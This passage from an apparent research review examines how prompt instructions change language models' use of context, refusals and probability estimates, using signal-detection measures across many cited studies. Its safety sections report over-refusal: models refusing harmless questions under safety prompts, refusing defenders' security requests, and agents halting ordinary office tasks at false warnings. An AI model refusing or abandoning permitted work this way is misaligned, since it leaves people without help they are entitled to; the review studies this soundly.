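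Qu and Gomes corrected 51% of the failures by doubling the output of 134 attention heads that worked against the wrong plan. Doubling a similar number of heads from other layers corrected 19%. The model evidently had components that counteracted the irrelevant clause, but their output was too weak to prevent these failures.

When a model writes out its reasoning, readers can sometimes see it misuse irrelevant text. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, reports that reasoning models often failed to filter out noise and would invent information that made it seem sensible. Tetlock and Boettger's students did something similar when they explained why Robert's cheerfulness should affect his grades. But noise in a tool's output can be false as well as irrelevant, so the agents may have had a harder task than the students.

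### Using more of the good context and more of the bad

If models ignored irrelevant text only because they ignored most text, any method that got them to use context would cause new errors. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, tested seven methods for changing how models use context, on 11 models. Each question came with one of three kinds of passage:

- a helpful passage, which contains the right answer
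- a conflicting passage, which contradicts what the model remembers
- an irrelevant passage, which says nothing about the answer

When the passage is helpful or conflicting, the model passes if it gives the passage's answer. Following a conflicting passage counts as success because the benchmark represents cases where the retrieved information is newer than the model's training. When the passage is irrelevant, the model passes if it gives the same answer it gave without any passage.

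The methods generally improved how a model handled either conflicting or irrelevant passages, but made it handle the other kind worse. One method suppresses the attention heads that draw on the model's memory, so that the passage has more influence. On a set of simple facts, it raised the share of conflicting passages that Qwen2.5-7B followed from 36% to 96%, but it also raised the share of irrelevant passages that changed the model's answer from 21% to 83%. Another method combines the model's predictions with and without the passage and is meant to protect against irrelevant text. With Qwen2.5-32B, it cut the share of irrelevant passages that changed the answer from 23% to 7%, but it also cut the share of conflicting passages that the model followed from 78% to 2%.

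Changing the prompt gave more varied results. Hagström and colleagues had twelve prompts for each dataset, six written by people and six by language models. The table compares the default prompt with the one they used for each model. The d′ values are calculated from their scores and count any change of answer after an irrelevant passage as a false alarm.

| Model and questions | Follows conflicting passage | Changes answer after irrelevant passage | d′ |
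|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, simple facts | 25.9% → 98.6% | 15.5% → 64.7% | 0.37 → 1.82 |
| GPT-4.1, simple facts | 25.7% → 95.6% | 4.0% → 6.0% | 1.10 → 3.26 |
| GPT-4.1, Natural Questions | 54.2% → 49.2% | 47.8% → 44.0% | 0.16 → 0.13 |

The prompt made Qwen much more likely to use conflicting passages, but irrelevant passages also changed its answer about four times as often as before. GPT-4.1 made nearly the same gain on the simple facts, and irrelevant passages changed its answer hardly more often than before. A stronger model can evidently start using relevant text without also being affected by irrelevant text, at least when the difference is obvious. Here it was very obvious, because the irrelevant passages were random facts about something else. The default prompt also contained no instructions, which left plenty of room for improvement.

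Natural Questions is a harder test because the irrelevant passages come from the same Wikipedia page as the answer. On this test, the prompt made GPT-4.1 slightly less responsive to both relevant and irrelevant passages, and d′ hardly changed. The low values of d′ are partly due to the scoring, which requires one particular answer for a hit but counts any change of answer as a false alarm. Some passages may also have been mislabelled as irrelevant, since about 14% of those with that label led at least five of nine models to switch to the correct answer.

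Cohere's Command A is specialised for answering from retrieved documents. With the default prompt, it followed every conflicting passage about simple facts, but it also changed its answer after 96% of the irrelevant passages. A test with only relevant passages would have given it a perfect score and missed this problem.

Hagström and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models were good at recognising irrelevant passages when asked directly, even though the same passages could change their answers. Checking relevance as a separate step might therefore help. But the models sometimes classified a passage as irrelevant because it contradicted what they had learned in training, even though a passage can be relevant whether or not it is true.

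### Safety judges that barely moved

Irrelevant text has little effect on some models. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges of whether a user's request is safe. One of its datasets contains 194 requests that use slang or mention events from after July 2024. The judges saw each request alone, with an explanation of the unfamiliar term, or with an explanation for a different request.

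The correct explanation raised the judges' average F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by 0.06. The irrelevant one caused no notable drop, and neither did irrelevant explanations in a second dataset, with 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese.

This is evidence that irrelevant text does not always do harm, but selectivity does not explain why the judges ignored it. They kept most of their verdicts whatever the context, and in the multilingual dataset even correct explanations gave no consistent benefit. The judges that changed their verdicts most often after relevant explanations also tended to change them most often after irrelevant ones, as one would expect if the judges differed mainly in how readily they respond to context. Nvidia's Nemotron safety guard changed most often with both kinds of explanation in both datasets. An overall score can also hide changes, because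 a verdict that becomes wrong cancels out another that becomes right.

The judges were more likely to change their verdicts on requests with rare words, which they presumably knew less about. Similarly, Hagström and colleagues found that the more strongly a model favoured a factual answer before seeing a passage, the less likely an irrelevant passage was to change it (a correlation of about 0.36). On the simple facts, strong prior belief also made models less likely to accept a conflicting passage (−0.44). In both studies, then, the prior knowledge or belief that protects a model from irrelevant text may also make it less likely to accept a correction.

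Alloula and colleagues also found that the judges often failed to follow instructions. Revised definitions of safety should have changed more than 15% of verdicts on the multilingual requests, but the judges changed about 5%. They followed the revised definitions more than twice as well when asked to sort the same requests into categories 1 and 2, with no mention of safety. An instruction may therefore have little effect of any kind where the model already tends strongly towards certain answers.

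### What an instruction to consider a factor could make worse

The more likely danger is that the model misuses the irrelevant text. Qu and Gomes kept a clause's numbers and length the same, and the model still made many more mistakes when the clause seemed to belong in the problem. Telling a model to consider a factor makes any fact about that factor seem to belong, just as people tend to assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason. If the instruction is to consider base rates and the prompt contains a statistic about the wrong group of people, the model may therefore include that statistic in its calculation.

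An instruction to consider neglected evidence is less able to increase the effect of irrelevant text when that text only disturbs the model's answer and isn't treated as evidence. In Kukreja and colleagues' example, the sentence about computers weakened the answer "Berlin", but the model didn't treat it as a reason for or against any capital. The instruction could still add to the disturbance, because it is also extra text and is irrelevant when the factor it mentions doesn't matter. This effect is probably small, since neutral text did little harm to the stronger models' performance.

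An experiment could separate the effect of extra text from the misuse of an irrelevant fact by comparing the instruction with a neutral sentence of the same length, on questions that contain an irrelevant fact about the named factor. If both caused the same number of errors, the extra text would be enough to explain them. If the instruction caused more, and the model's written reasoning relied on the irrelevant fact, that would suggest misuse. Shi and colleagues ran part of this comparison for the opposite instruction, which told the model it could ignore information. Telling the model only to solve school maths problems made no significant difference, so the gain from their instruction came from the permission to ignore information. None of these studies ran the comparison for an instruction to consider something.

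## Instructions to put safety first

Many developers add a safety instruction to the system prompt, telling the model to consider whether a request could lead to harm. Refusing a harmful request counts as a hit, and refusing a harmless one counts as a false alarm, which researchers call over-refusal.

### Dangerous words in harmless questions

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 200 harmful questions that closely resemble them. One harmless question is about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and its harmful partner is about killing a person. The word "kill" appears in both, so within this test it is irrelevant evidence. In ordinary use it may be weak evidence of harm, since requests that contain it are probably harmful more often than requests that don't.

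Röttger and colleagues tested two then-current models with and without a safety prompt. The refusal rates in the table count only full refusals, and the last two columns are calculated from those rates.

| Model | Harmful questions refused | Harmless questions refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.5% → 87.5% | 0.8% → 9.6% | 1.7 → 2.5 | 1.6 → 0.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.5% → 99.5% | 14% → 38% | 3.0 → 2.9 | −0.4 → −1.1 |

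Both thresholds fell sharply. Mistral's d′ also rose, so its prompt may have helped it distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones, although the d′ value without the prompt depends on only two refusals among 250 harmless questions. Mistral's developer had deliberately left the model unmoderated, and without the prompt it complied with most of the harmful questions. Llama 2 already refused nearly all of them, so its prompt could add little except refusals of harmless questions.

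Without the prompt, Llama 2 readily explained why Hitler invaded Poland. With it, the model refused to engage with any question that mentioned Hitler. For questions with an explicitly safe setting, such as how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft, full refusals rose from 60% to 96%. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole question. Meta dropped the prompt after this and other criticism.

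### Eight kinds of prompt on the same requests

Gupta and Tanwisuth ran the most direct test of whether safety instructions improve judgement. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families and gave 13 models the same requests under each prompt. The Answer prompts are instructions to help directly where possible. The Refuse prompts are instructions to put safety first, such as "Prioritize preventing harm over completing the task." The Clarify prompts are instructions to resolve ambiguity, the Evidence prompts not to answer without enough information, and the Safe Help prompts to give whatever help is safe. The other three families concern conflicting instructions and text from outside sources.

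Each family of prompts had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority. Explicit prompts also stated when it applied, and the clearest prompts added what to do in uncertain cases.

Ten open-weight models responded to 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured how much of the variation in d′ and c came from the model, the prompt family and the clarity of the wording. They used partial η², the share of variation that one factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain.

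| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The choice of model had the largest effect on both discriminability (d′) and the criterion. Average d′ ranged from 0.98 for a DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Prompt family explained much more of the variation in the criterion than in discriminability, and clarity had no significant effect on discriminability.

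All 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts (average c of 0.302) than under Answer prompts (0.553). If d′ stays at 2.4, switching from Answer to Refuse prompts raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%.

Clearer wording had a similar effect. The criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with the clearest, while d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). Several of the clearest prompts also covered when not to refuse. One Refuse prompt warned against refusing to analyse text that merely mentions something unsafe. The nearly constant d′ is therefore surprising, because in Yoon and colleagues' test of stored preferences, an instruction that covered both using and withholding a preference raised d′ considerably. But the clarity figures average over all eight families, so they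 don't show what such a warning did within the Refuse family.

d′ was lower with Evidence prompts (2.25) and Clarify prompts (2.28) than with Answer prompts (2.46). The scoring may partly explain why an instruction not to guess lowered d′. If a model answered a harmful request with a question, that counted as a miss, even though the model had given no harmful help.

The main analysis left out the condition with no system prompt, so it compares kinds of prompt and doesn't measure the effect of adding a safety prompt where there was none. The small average effect on d′ may also hide larger effects in individual models, because the direction of the differences between families varied from model to model.

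The evidence on frontier models is thin. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth scored GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. The 28 requests that all 13 models shared included just eight harmful ones, too few to estimate a hit rate well. The main result holds without these three models, with prompt family explaining 0.360 of the criterion and 0.063 of discriminability.

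A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the responses without seeing the requests. One human rater checked 105 responses and agreed with the final automated label on 68.6% of them. Agreement was better for refusals, on which d′ and c depend. Of the 21 responses that the rater called refusals, 18 had the same automated label. All the checked responses came from the frontier models, so no one checked the labels for the other ten models.

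Other studies also find that a model's refusal rate is a poor measure of its judgement. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models biology requests that kept the task the same and varied only how risky its subject was. Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best but ranked only seventh in refusal rate. In a smaller test of five models, four other system prompts changed the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 percentage points and those of the other three by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A refusal threshold can even move for reasons unrelated to safety. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found such shifts in 17 of 22 model settings.

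### What a safety prompt changes inside a model

In an earlier study, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) looked for the same distinction in models' internal representations. They considered two explanations of why safety prompts work. Models might fail to recognise harmful requests without a safety prompt, or they might already recognise the harm but fail to refuse until the prompt makes refusal more likely.

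Zheng and colleagues made 100 pairs of questions, one harmful and one harmless, with each pair built around the same verb. In one pair, the harmful question is about capturing a person and the harmless one is about capturing precious moments with a camera. They gave each question to eight open models with 7 billion parameters, both without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. For every version, they took the model's internal state at the end of the input, just before it begins to answer, and reduced it to two dimensions to plot it.

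The harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't noticeably separate them further. The prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where models refuse, which favours the second explanation. But a two-dimensional plot might not show a subtle improvement in separation, and there was little room for improvement because the groups were already well apart.

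The models' answers varied more than the plots did. Meta's safety prompt reduced the share of harmful questions that a newer version of Mistral 7B complied with from 27% to 0%, and raised its refusals of harmless questions only from 0% to 2%, so its behaviour distinguished the two kinds of question better. Meta's own Llama 2 complied with no harmful questions even without the prompt, and adding it raised the model's refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

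These results can fit with the plots. A question about photographing a family trip is far from the refusal threshold of a model like Mistral, so the threshold can fall a lot without affecting such questions. Lowering it then looks like better judgement, even if the model recognises harm no better than before. Llama 2 was already close to refusing some of the harmless questions, so the same prompt caused more refusals of harmless questions. XSTest's results for its two models follow the same pattern.

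Zheng and colleagues also showed that added input can affect harmful and harmless requests differently. They replaced the words of a safety prompt with adjustable numbers and trained these to move harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. On a separate set of harmful requests, this cut compliance to 1.4%, from 10.3% with Meta's written prompt. The difference in how requests were moved came from training, so the result doesn't show that any written instruction could do the same.

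In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had two 7-billion-parameter models classify questions as safe or unsafe and calculated how strongly words like "kill" influenced the classification. These words had about as much influence in safe questions as in unsafe ones. A system prompt that emphasised safety increased their influence in every layer of the model.

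This comes close to showing that a safety instruction makes a model give more weight to irrelevant evidence. However, the measure is attention to the word "kill", not refusals. Extra attention to that word could also help a model that uses the rest of the sentence to work out what is being killed.

### Harmless phrases that trigger refusals

Training can teach a model to associate harmless phrases with refusal. Developers train models on harmful requests paired with refusals, but these requests also contain harmless phrases. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. The request includes "Can you help me" and "create a video", which the model may also learn to associate with refusal. Xue and colleagues call such phrases refusal triggers.

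To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. They gave these harmless versions to a Llama 3 model whose safety training had been undone, then taught the model to refuse again and gave it the same versions.

| Harmless request | Refused before training | Refused after training |
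|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful original | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Loosest rewording | 2.0% | 45.4% |

The model in this table was trained on a mix of refusals and ordinary helpful answers. After training on refusals alone, the corresponding refusal rates were 100% and 96%, but those rates are less informative because nothing in that training taught the model to answer. The 26-point gap in the table is better evidence that resemblance to the training examples raised refusals. But the model also refused 45% of the loosest rewordings, which means it had become much more likely to refuse in general.

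Xue and colleagues then used the harmless versions as examples of requests to answer. After training with 248 of these, the model refused 1% of school maths problems, compared with 96% after training with about 22,000 general-purpose examples. But it also became less safe on one set of harmful requests, where the share it failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

Phrases that should make a model less likely to refuse can also trigger refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of those without. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which the student mentioned being authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others.

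Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would produce the same difference. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from refused requests, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this drop could be chance, since a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If the effect is real, the models were treating evidence of a legitimate purpose as evidence of a harmful one, perhaps because people who want to get around safety training often claim to be authorised.

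A safety instruction doesn't always cause many false refusals. *SkillShield* (2026) adds security rules to the system prompts of coding assistants. When the rules usually named specific dangerous commands, models refused an average of only 0.11–0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks. When the rules were broader principles drawn from past failures, average refusal rates were as high as 1.49%. However, the commands named in the specific rules rarely appear in ordinary tasks, so this was an easy test of those rules. A fairer test would use harmless tasks that contain the commands.

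### Agents that stop at false warnings

None of these safety tests involved an AI agent, but *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested three agents on 51 pairs of office-type tasks. One version of each pair is an ordinary task that the agent should complete. The other adds an urgent notice that forbids any action on the item, although the official records still show nothing wrong. The sample notice that Xiao prints describes its own source as unverified and low-trust. The table shows how often an agent completed the ordinary task but failed the version with the false notice.

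| Agent | Default prompt | Caution prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini completed 96% of the ordinary tasks with either prompt, so the caution prompt did not make it less likely to complete tasks in general. A developer who checked only ordinary tasks would have found no problem. GPT-5.4 completed 71% of the ordinary tasks with the caution prompt, down from 88% with the other prompt.

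In one transcript, DeepSeek's agent noticed that the file's records listed it as approved with no restrictions, which should have settled the matter. But it gave more weight to the false warning, writing that it had "treated the visible banner as authoritative", and stopped.

The wording of the caution prompt explains much of this. It included an instruction to look actively for warnings and the rule "If you find ANY such indication, do not proceed". An agent that stopped at a false notice was following that rule, which required it to stop at any warning, credible or not. A milder instruction to keep safety in mind might do less harm. Some of the stops were also arguably reasonable, since a careful employee might ask a manager about such a notice before going ahead.

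Xiao also tried a prompt that asked agents to check a warning against official records or the content itself before stopping. The files carried an added label showing how far to trust each source, so the agents had help judging the warnings. The three agents distinguished false warnings from real ones well. On 15 document tasks, they stopped at 0%, 27% and 0% of the false warnings. When Xiao changed the official records to make the restriction real, they stopped 100%, 93% and 93% of the time.

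The results were worse on 16 publishing tasks. GPT-5.4 stopped at 62% of the false warnings and 69% of the real restrictions, so it barely distinguished between them. The samples are small, mostly with one run per task. Xiao did not report how the caution prompt affected responses to real restrictions, so its effect on d′ is unknown.

### When extra refusals are worth it

A safety prompt that only lowers the threshold for refusing can still be worth using if harmful answers are much worse than refusals. Röttger and colleagues consider some over-refusal reasonable if it makes a model significantly safer, because over-refusal "does not obviously cause harm itself".

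Whether the argument works for a particular prompt depends on how much the extra refusals improve safety. In XSTest, Mistral's prompt raised the refusal rate by 64 percentage points for harmful questions and about 9 for harmless ones. That improvement outweighs the added refusals of harmless questions under almost any view of how bad those refusals are. For the difference between Answer and Refuse prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's data, the corresponding estimates above are about 7 points and 3 points.

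Llama 2's prompt was a much worse trade. It added 2 points to full refusals of harmful questions and 24 to full refusals of harmless ones. Even the 2 points overstate the gain, because Llama 2 never fully complied with a harmful question even without the prompt. The prompt turned four partial refusals into full ones and made the model fully refuse 60 more harmless questions, which should seem a poor result even to someone who gives great weight to preventing harm.

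The results differ because the models started at different thresholds. If d′ is fixed, each time the threshold is lowered further, the model refuses fewer additional harmful requests for each additional harmless one it refuses. Harmless requests also greatly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use, so each added point of over-refusal means many more harmless requests are refused.

Refusal can also do harm. The students in Campbell and colleagues' data were defending computers under attack, and the models refused 43.8% of their requests for help securing a system. A person can rephrase the request or look for help elsewhere, but an agent working alone may leave the system exposed.

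### Questions and partial help instead of refusal

Some requests call for a response between a full answer and a refusal. A model can ask what the user wants when a request is ambiguous, or help with the safe part when only some of it is dangerous. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore also sorted the responses into six types and checked whether each kind of prompt produced the intended behaviour.

| Prompt family | Response it aims for | Share under other families | Share under this family |
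|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify | Clarifying question | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Safe Help | Limited help or a safe alternative | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Refuse | Refusal | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Answer | Direct answer | 43.0% | 49.0% |

The largest of these changes was in how often models asked clarifying questions. Asking can spare a model from guessing what the user wants, which is useful when a prompt can't improve its guesses. But the figures combine all the requests, including many about conflicting instructions, so they don't show whether models asked more questions about ambiguous requests in particular or about requests in general. Only a crossed design could distinguish these possibilities.

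The figures for safe help are less reliable. The human rater found 27 cases of it among the 105 checked responses, but only five of those had the same automated label. Of the others, 15 were labeled as direct answers and six as refusals. Safe help may therefore be much more common than the table shows, and the true effect of asking for it could be larger or smaller than 4 points.

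## Instructions to use base rates and correct for bias in estimates

An instruction to use base rates is easier to check than a safety instruction, because probability theory often gives the right answer. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who don't, and 1% of people tested have the disease. Out of 1,000 people tested, 9 with the disease and 99 without it test positive, so someone who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of having it.

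Base-rate neglect, the usual mistake in the cab problem, here means giving too little weight to the 1%. Someone who ignores the 1% completely may answer 90%. In *Two base rates, two weights*, Shavit (2026) describes doctors making this mistake when they confuse how often the test detects the disease with how likely someone who tests positive is to have it.

The opposite error is to use a base rate from the wrong group. Suppose the patient took the test at a specialist clinic, where 30% of patients have the disease. A positive result from the same test then means a 79% chance of disease. If the prompt also mentions that 1% of the general population has the disease, a model told to use base rates may use that figure and answer 8%. An answer of 90%, which ignores base rates, would be much closer.

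### How much weight models give a stated base rate

Older models often neglected base rates. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 did so about as often as people do. Newer models rarely do when a problem sets out all the numbers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, problems like the one above with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. When they answered with a single number, their errors were close to zero, so an instruction to use the base rate would have had almost nothing to correct.

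Problems written as stories were harder for an older model, GPT-4o mini, which was off by an average of 10.9 percentage points. Jhang then had it write the starting probability, the effect of the evidence and the final estimate on separate lines, and told it not to copy a background percentage as its answer. The average error fell to 6.4 points, but each condition had only four problems, and the base rate was relevant in all of them.

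Models can also give a base rate too much weight. Laubrock tested whether models can tell AI texts from human ones, using prompts that said 20% of the texts were by AI and others that said 80%. Raising the stated rate from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 if a model takes the rate at face value. Before post-training, it multiplied the six models' odds by only 1.2 to 4.1 on average. After post-training, it multiplied the odds by at least 39 for five of the six models, and by more than 50,000 for one of those five.

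Post-trained models gave more extreme odds overall, so the base rate did not always gain as much weight relative to the text. The size of the effect also depended on wording. For one Gemma model, the multiplier fell from about 42,000 to about 270 when the prompt stated the share of human texts first. Laubrock varied the stated share rather than an instruction to use it, but such an instruction is unnecessary when a model already overweights the base rate.

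*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 16 models some scenarios that stated the relevant rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%. Every model reported the rate exactly, but that rate was always the right answer, so a model that copied any percentage in the prompt would also have passed.

Apparently no one has published an experiment that gives models a base rate for the wrong group, with and without an instruction to use base rates. Jhang's problems could easily be adapted for this by adding a version that states another group's rate alongside the correct rate for the patient's own group. Raising the correct rate from 1% to 30% should multiply the odds of disease by about 42, while changing the other group's rate should not affect the answer. If the instruction made models respond more to both rates, it would have the same flaw that Fischhoff and Bar-Hillel found in their focusing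 techniques for people.

### Forecasting prompts

Forecasters have to choose the reference class themselves. To find a base rate for a company going bankrupt this year, they have to decide whether to count all companies, large ones, or large ones with similar debts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether prompts can help with this and other parts of forecasting. They gave GPT-4o, two Claude 3.5 models and Llama 3.1 405B the same 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024, using a plain control prompt and 37 variations on it.

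They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a negative change in score in the table is an improvement. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and the four models did only a little better, averaging between 0.208 and 0.227.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% |
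|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.014 | 42.7% | 15.2 points |
| Base Rate First | −0.011 | 42.8% | 15.9 points |
| Chain of Thought | −0.011 | 43.5% | 17.2 points |
| Multiple Reference Classes | −0.004 | 44.3% | 13.9 points |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 | 47.6% | 19.9 points |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | +0.033 | 47.0% | 17.5 points |

Base Rate First required the model to find the historical frequency of similar events first, then consider the details and adjust. Its gain of 0.011 was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested. In the main analysis, only the two prompts at the bottom of the table differed significantly from the control, and both made the forecasts worse. In a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and between models, Base Rate First and Frequency-Based Reasoning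 were significantly better than the control.

Even the small gains may not reflect better judgement. The two base-rate prompts had the lowest average forecasts of all 38, and the five prompts with the highest averages all scored worse than the control. One would expect this pattern if most of the events didn't happen. If 30% of them did, for example, lowering every forecast by 2.5 percentage points would improve the Brier score by 0.007, about two thirds of Base Rate First's gain. In signal detection terms, the model would be less ready to say yes but no better at telling which events were likely.

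The Bayesian Reasoning prompt included the textbook instruction to start from a prior probability and update it on specific information. Forecasts became worse and moved further from 50%, as they would if the models had treated weak evidence as strong. But this doesn't prove that they did, because the step-by-step prompt (Chain of Thought) also moved forecasts further from 50%, and its scores were slightly better than the control's. The models also had to supply the evidence themselves, and Schoenegger and colleagues did not vary whether it was relevant. They guess that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning.

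In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the better prompts from the first study, while others came from published research or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt generators. None improved the forecasts significantly. Base Rate First combined with step-by-step reasoning made no difference. Base Rate First combined with Frequency-Based Reasoning lowered the average forecast to 38.4% but improved the score by only 0.004. The only significant change came from a prompt written by experienced human forecasters, which worsened the score by 0.023.

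All six models are old, and AI forecasting has improved a great deal since. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasters tied statistically with a team of ten professionals on questions from May to August 2026. A better forecaster may gain less from a reminder about base rates, or may be better at finding the right reference class when reminded. We can't tell which from Schoenegger and colleagues' results.

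### Telling a model to be rational

People who forecast prices tend to expect recent movements to continue. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found the same tendency in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. They gave it twelve months of returns for companies in the S&P 500, without names or dates, and had it forecast the next month's return. The latest return had a weight of 0.394 in the forecasts, so a return 10 percentage points higher last month raised the forecast by about 3.9 points.

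| | Weight on the latest month's return |
|---|---|
| No added instruction | 0.394 |
| "You are a sophisticated rational investor." | 0.430 |
| Warning about extrapolation | 0.234 |
| Extra training on past returns | −0.120 |
| Relationship in the actual returns | −0.048 |

The rational-investor instruction slightly increased the bias. It doesn't identify an error, so it gives no grounds for changing forecasts that the model already rates as rational. The more specific warning defined extrapolation bias, listed "longer-term patterns, base rates, or the possibility of reversion" among the things people neglect, and ended with an instruction to avoid the bias. It removed about 40% of the weight on the latest return but left most of the bias in place. The extra training may have overcorrected, because the trained model predicted a stronger reversal than the actual returns showed in the test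 period.

Gao and colleagues also used artificial series of numbers, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise. When the fraction is zero, the latest value is irrelevant and the best forecast is always the long-run average. The model's forecasts varied almost as much as the numbers themselves, with a standard deviation of 18.9 against 20, so it was treating noise as evidence. For every 10 points by which it raised a forecast, the outcome fell short by 4.6 points on average. The shortfall was 4.7 points with the rational-investor instruction and 4.4 with the warning. When the fraction was one, so that the latest value was the best forecast, the warning had a larger effect, reducing the shortfall from 2.6 points to 1.5.

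The measure is unsuited to showing how well the warning worked where the latest value was irrelevant. If a model always forecasts the same fraction of an irrelevant latest value, the shortfall is 5 points in 10, however large or small that fraction is. So the warning could have cut the weight on noise considerably without changing the result much. The warning didn't overcorrect, since some overreaction remained in all six kinds of series.

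Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, had slightly more success with a similar instruction. They gave 12 models from 2023 and 2024 16 classic questions that reveal biases in people, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. Telling the models to think as a rational investor who maximises expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability) raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and by 3.3 points on beliefs, though the increase on beliefs was only marginally significant.

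On three questions about gambles, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, but it didn't improve the answers. They also tried a summary of how people misjudge risk, with an instruction to avoid those mistakes. Rational answers then fell by about 29 points, and answers that matched the typical human mistake rose by about 20. The instruction strengthened the bias it was meant to remove, rather than overcorrecting for it.

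Bini and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload. But the four-step procedure was also long and did no comparable harm, so the summary's content may matter more than its length. The summary described in detail what people tend to choose, and the models may have reproduced those choices despite the instruction at the end.

They found something similar with number series like those of Gao and colleagues. Three large models made roughly correct short-term forecasts when they were told only that the process was stable and random. When given a fuller description of the process, they overestimated how long each change would last. The description was accurate and relevant, so even useful information can make a model's estimates worse.

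### Warning a model about its optimism

Cho and Koshiyama tested models for optimism by asking them to estimate the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. The two estimates should add up to 100%. Their measure, Skew, is the sum minus 100, and they count positive values as optimism and negative values as pessimism. On 60 scenarios without a stated base rate, 14 of the 16 models had positive scores, including GPT-5.4 with +10.0. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7.

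This is a doubtful measure of optimism because it treats success and failure the same way. A model that rates every outcome 5 points too likely, good or bad, scores +10, while a very optimistic model that answers 95% for success and 5% for failure scores zero. Cho and Koshiyama notice part of the problem, noting that GPT-5.4 mini's estimates for good and bad outcomes both averaged above 50%. A positive Skew shows that a model's answers are inconsistent, but the inconsistency may come from overrating whichever outcome the question mentions.

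They then told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often biased toward optimism and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. Cho and Koshiyama compare this fall of about 3.6 points with the Skew of 10 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias, which would be a small improvement. But the average would also fall this much if the model took a few points off every estimate, including those that were already right or too low. The scenarios have no known correct probabilities to check the estimates against.

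The warning could also do harm if a developer gave it to every model. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already gave success and failure estimates that added up to less than 100%. If the warning lowered both estimates, these models' answers would become less consistent. Cho and Koshiyama tested the warning only on GPT-5.4.

### Asking for several estimates

The average of several guesses by one person is sometimes more accurate than that person's first guess. Jhang tested whether the same is true of models by asking them for five estimates in one reply, with a weight for each, and taking the weighted average. This method is meant to prompt more thought about the possible answers without naming a bias or a direction in which to correct it.

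The method reduced error for some models and increased it for others. On the base-rate problems that gave all the numbers, it increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error by about 1 point and slightly reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's. On the story problems, it raised GPT-4o mini's error from 10.9 points to 19.3 but reduced a small Qwen model's from 29.9 to 18.3.

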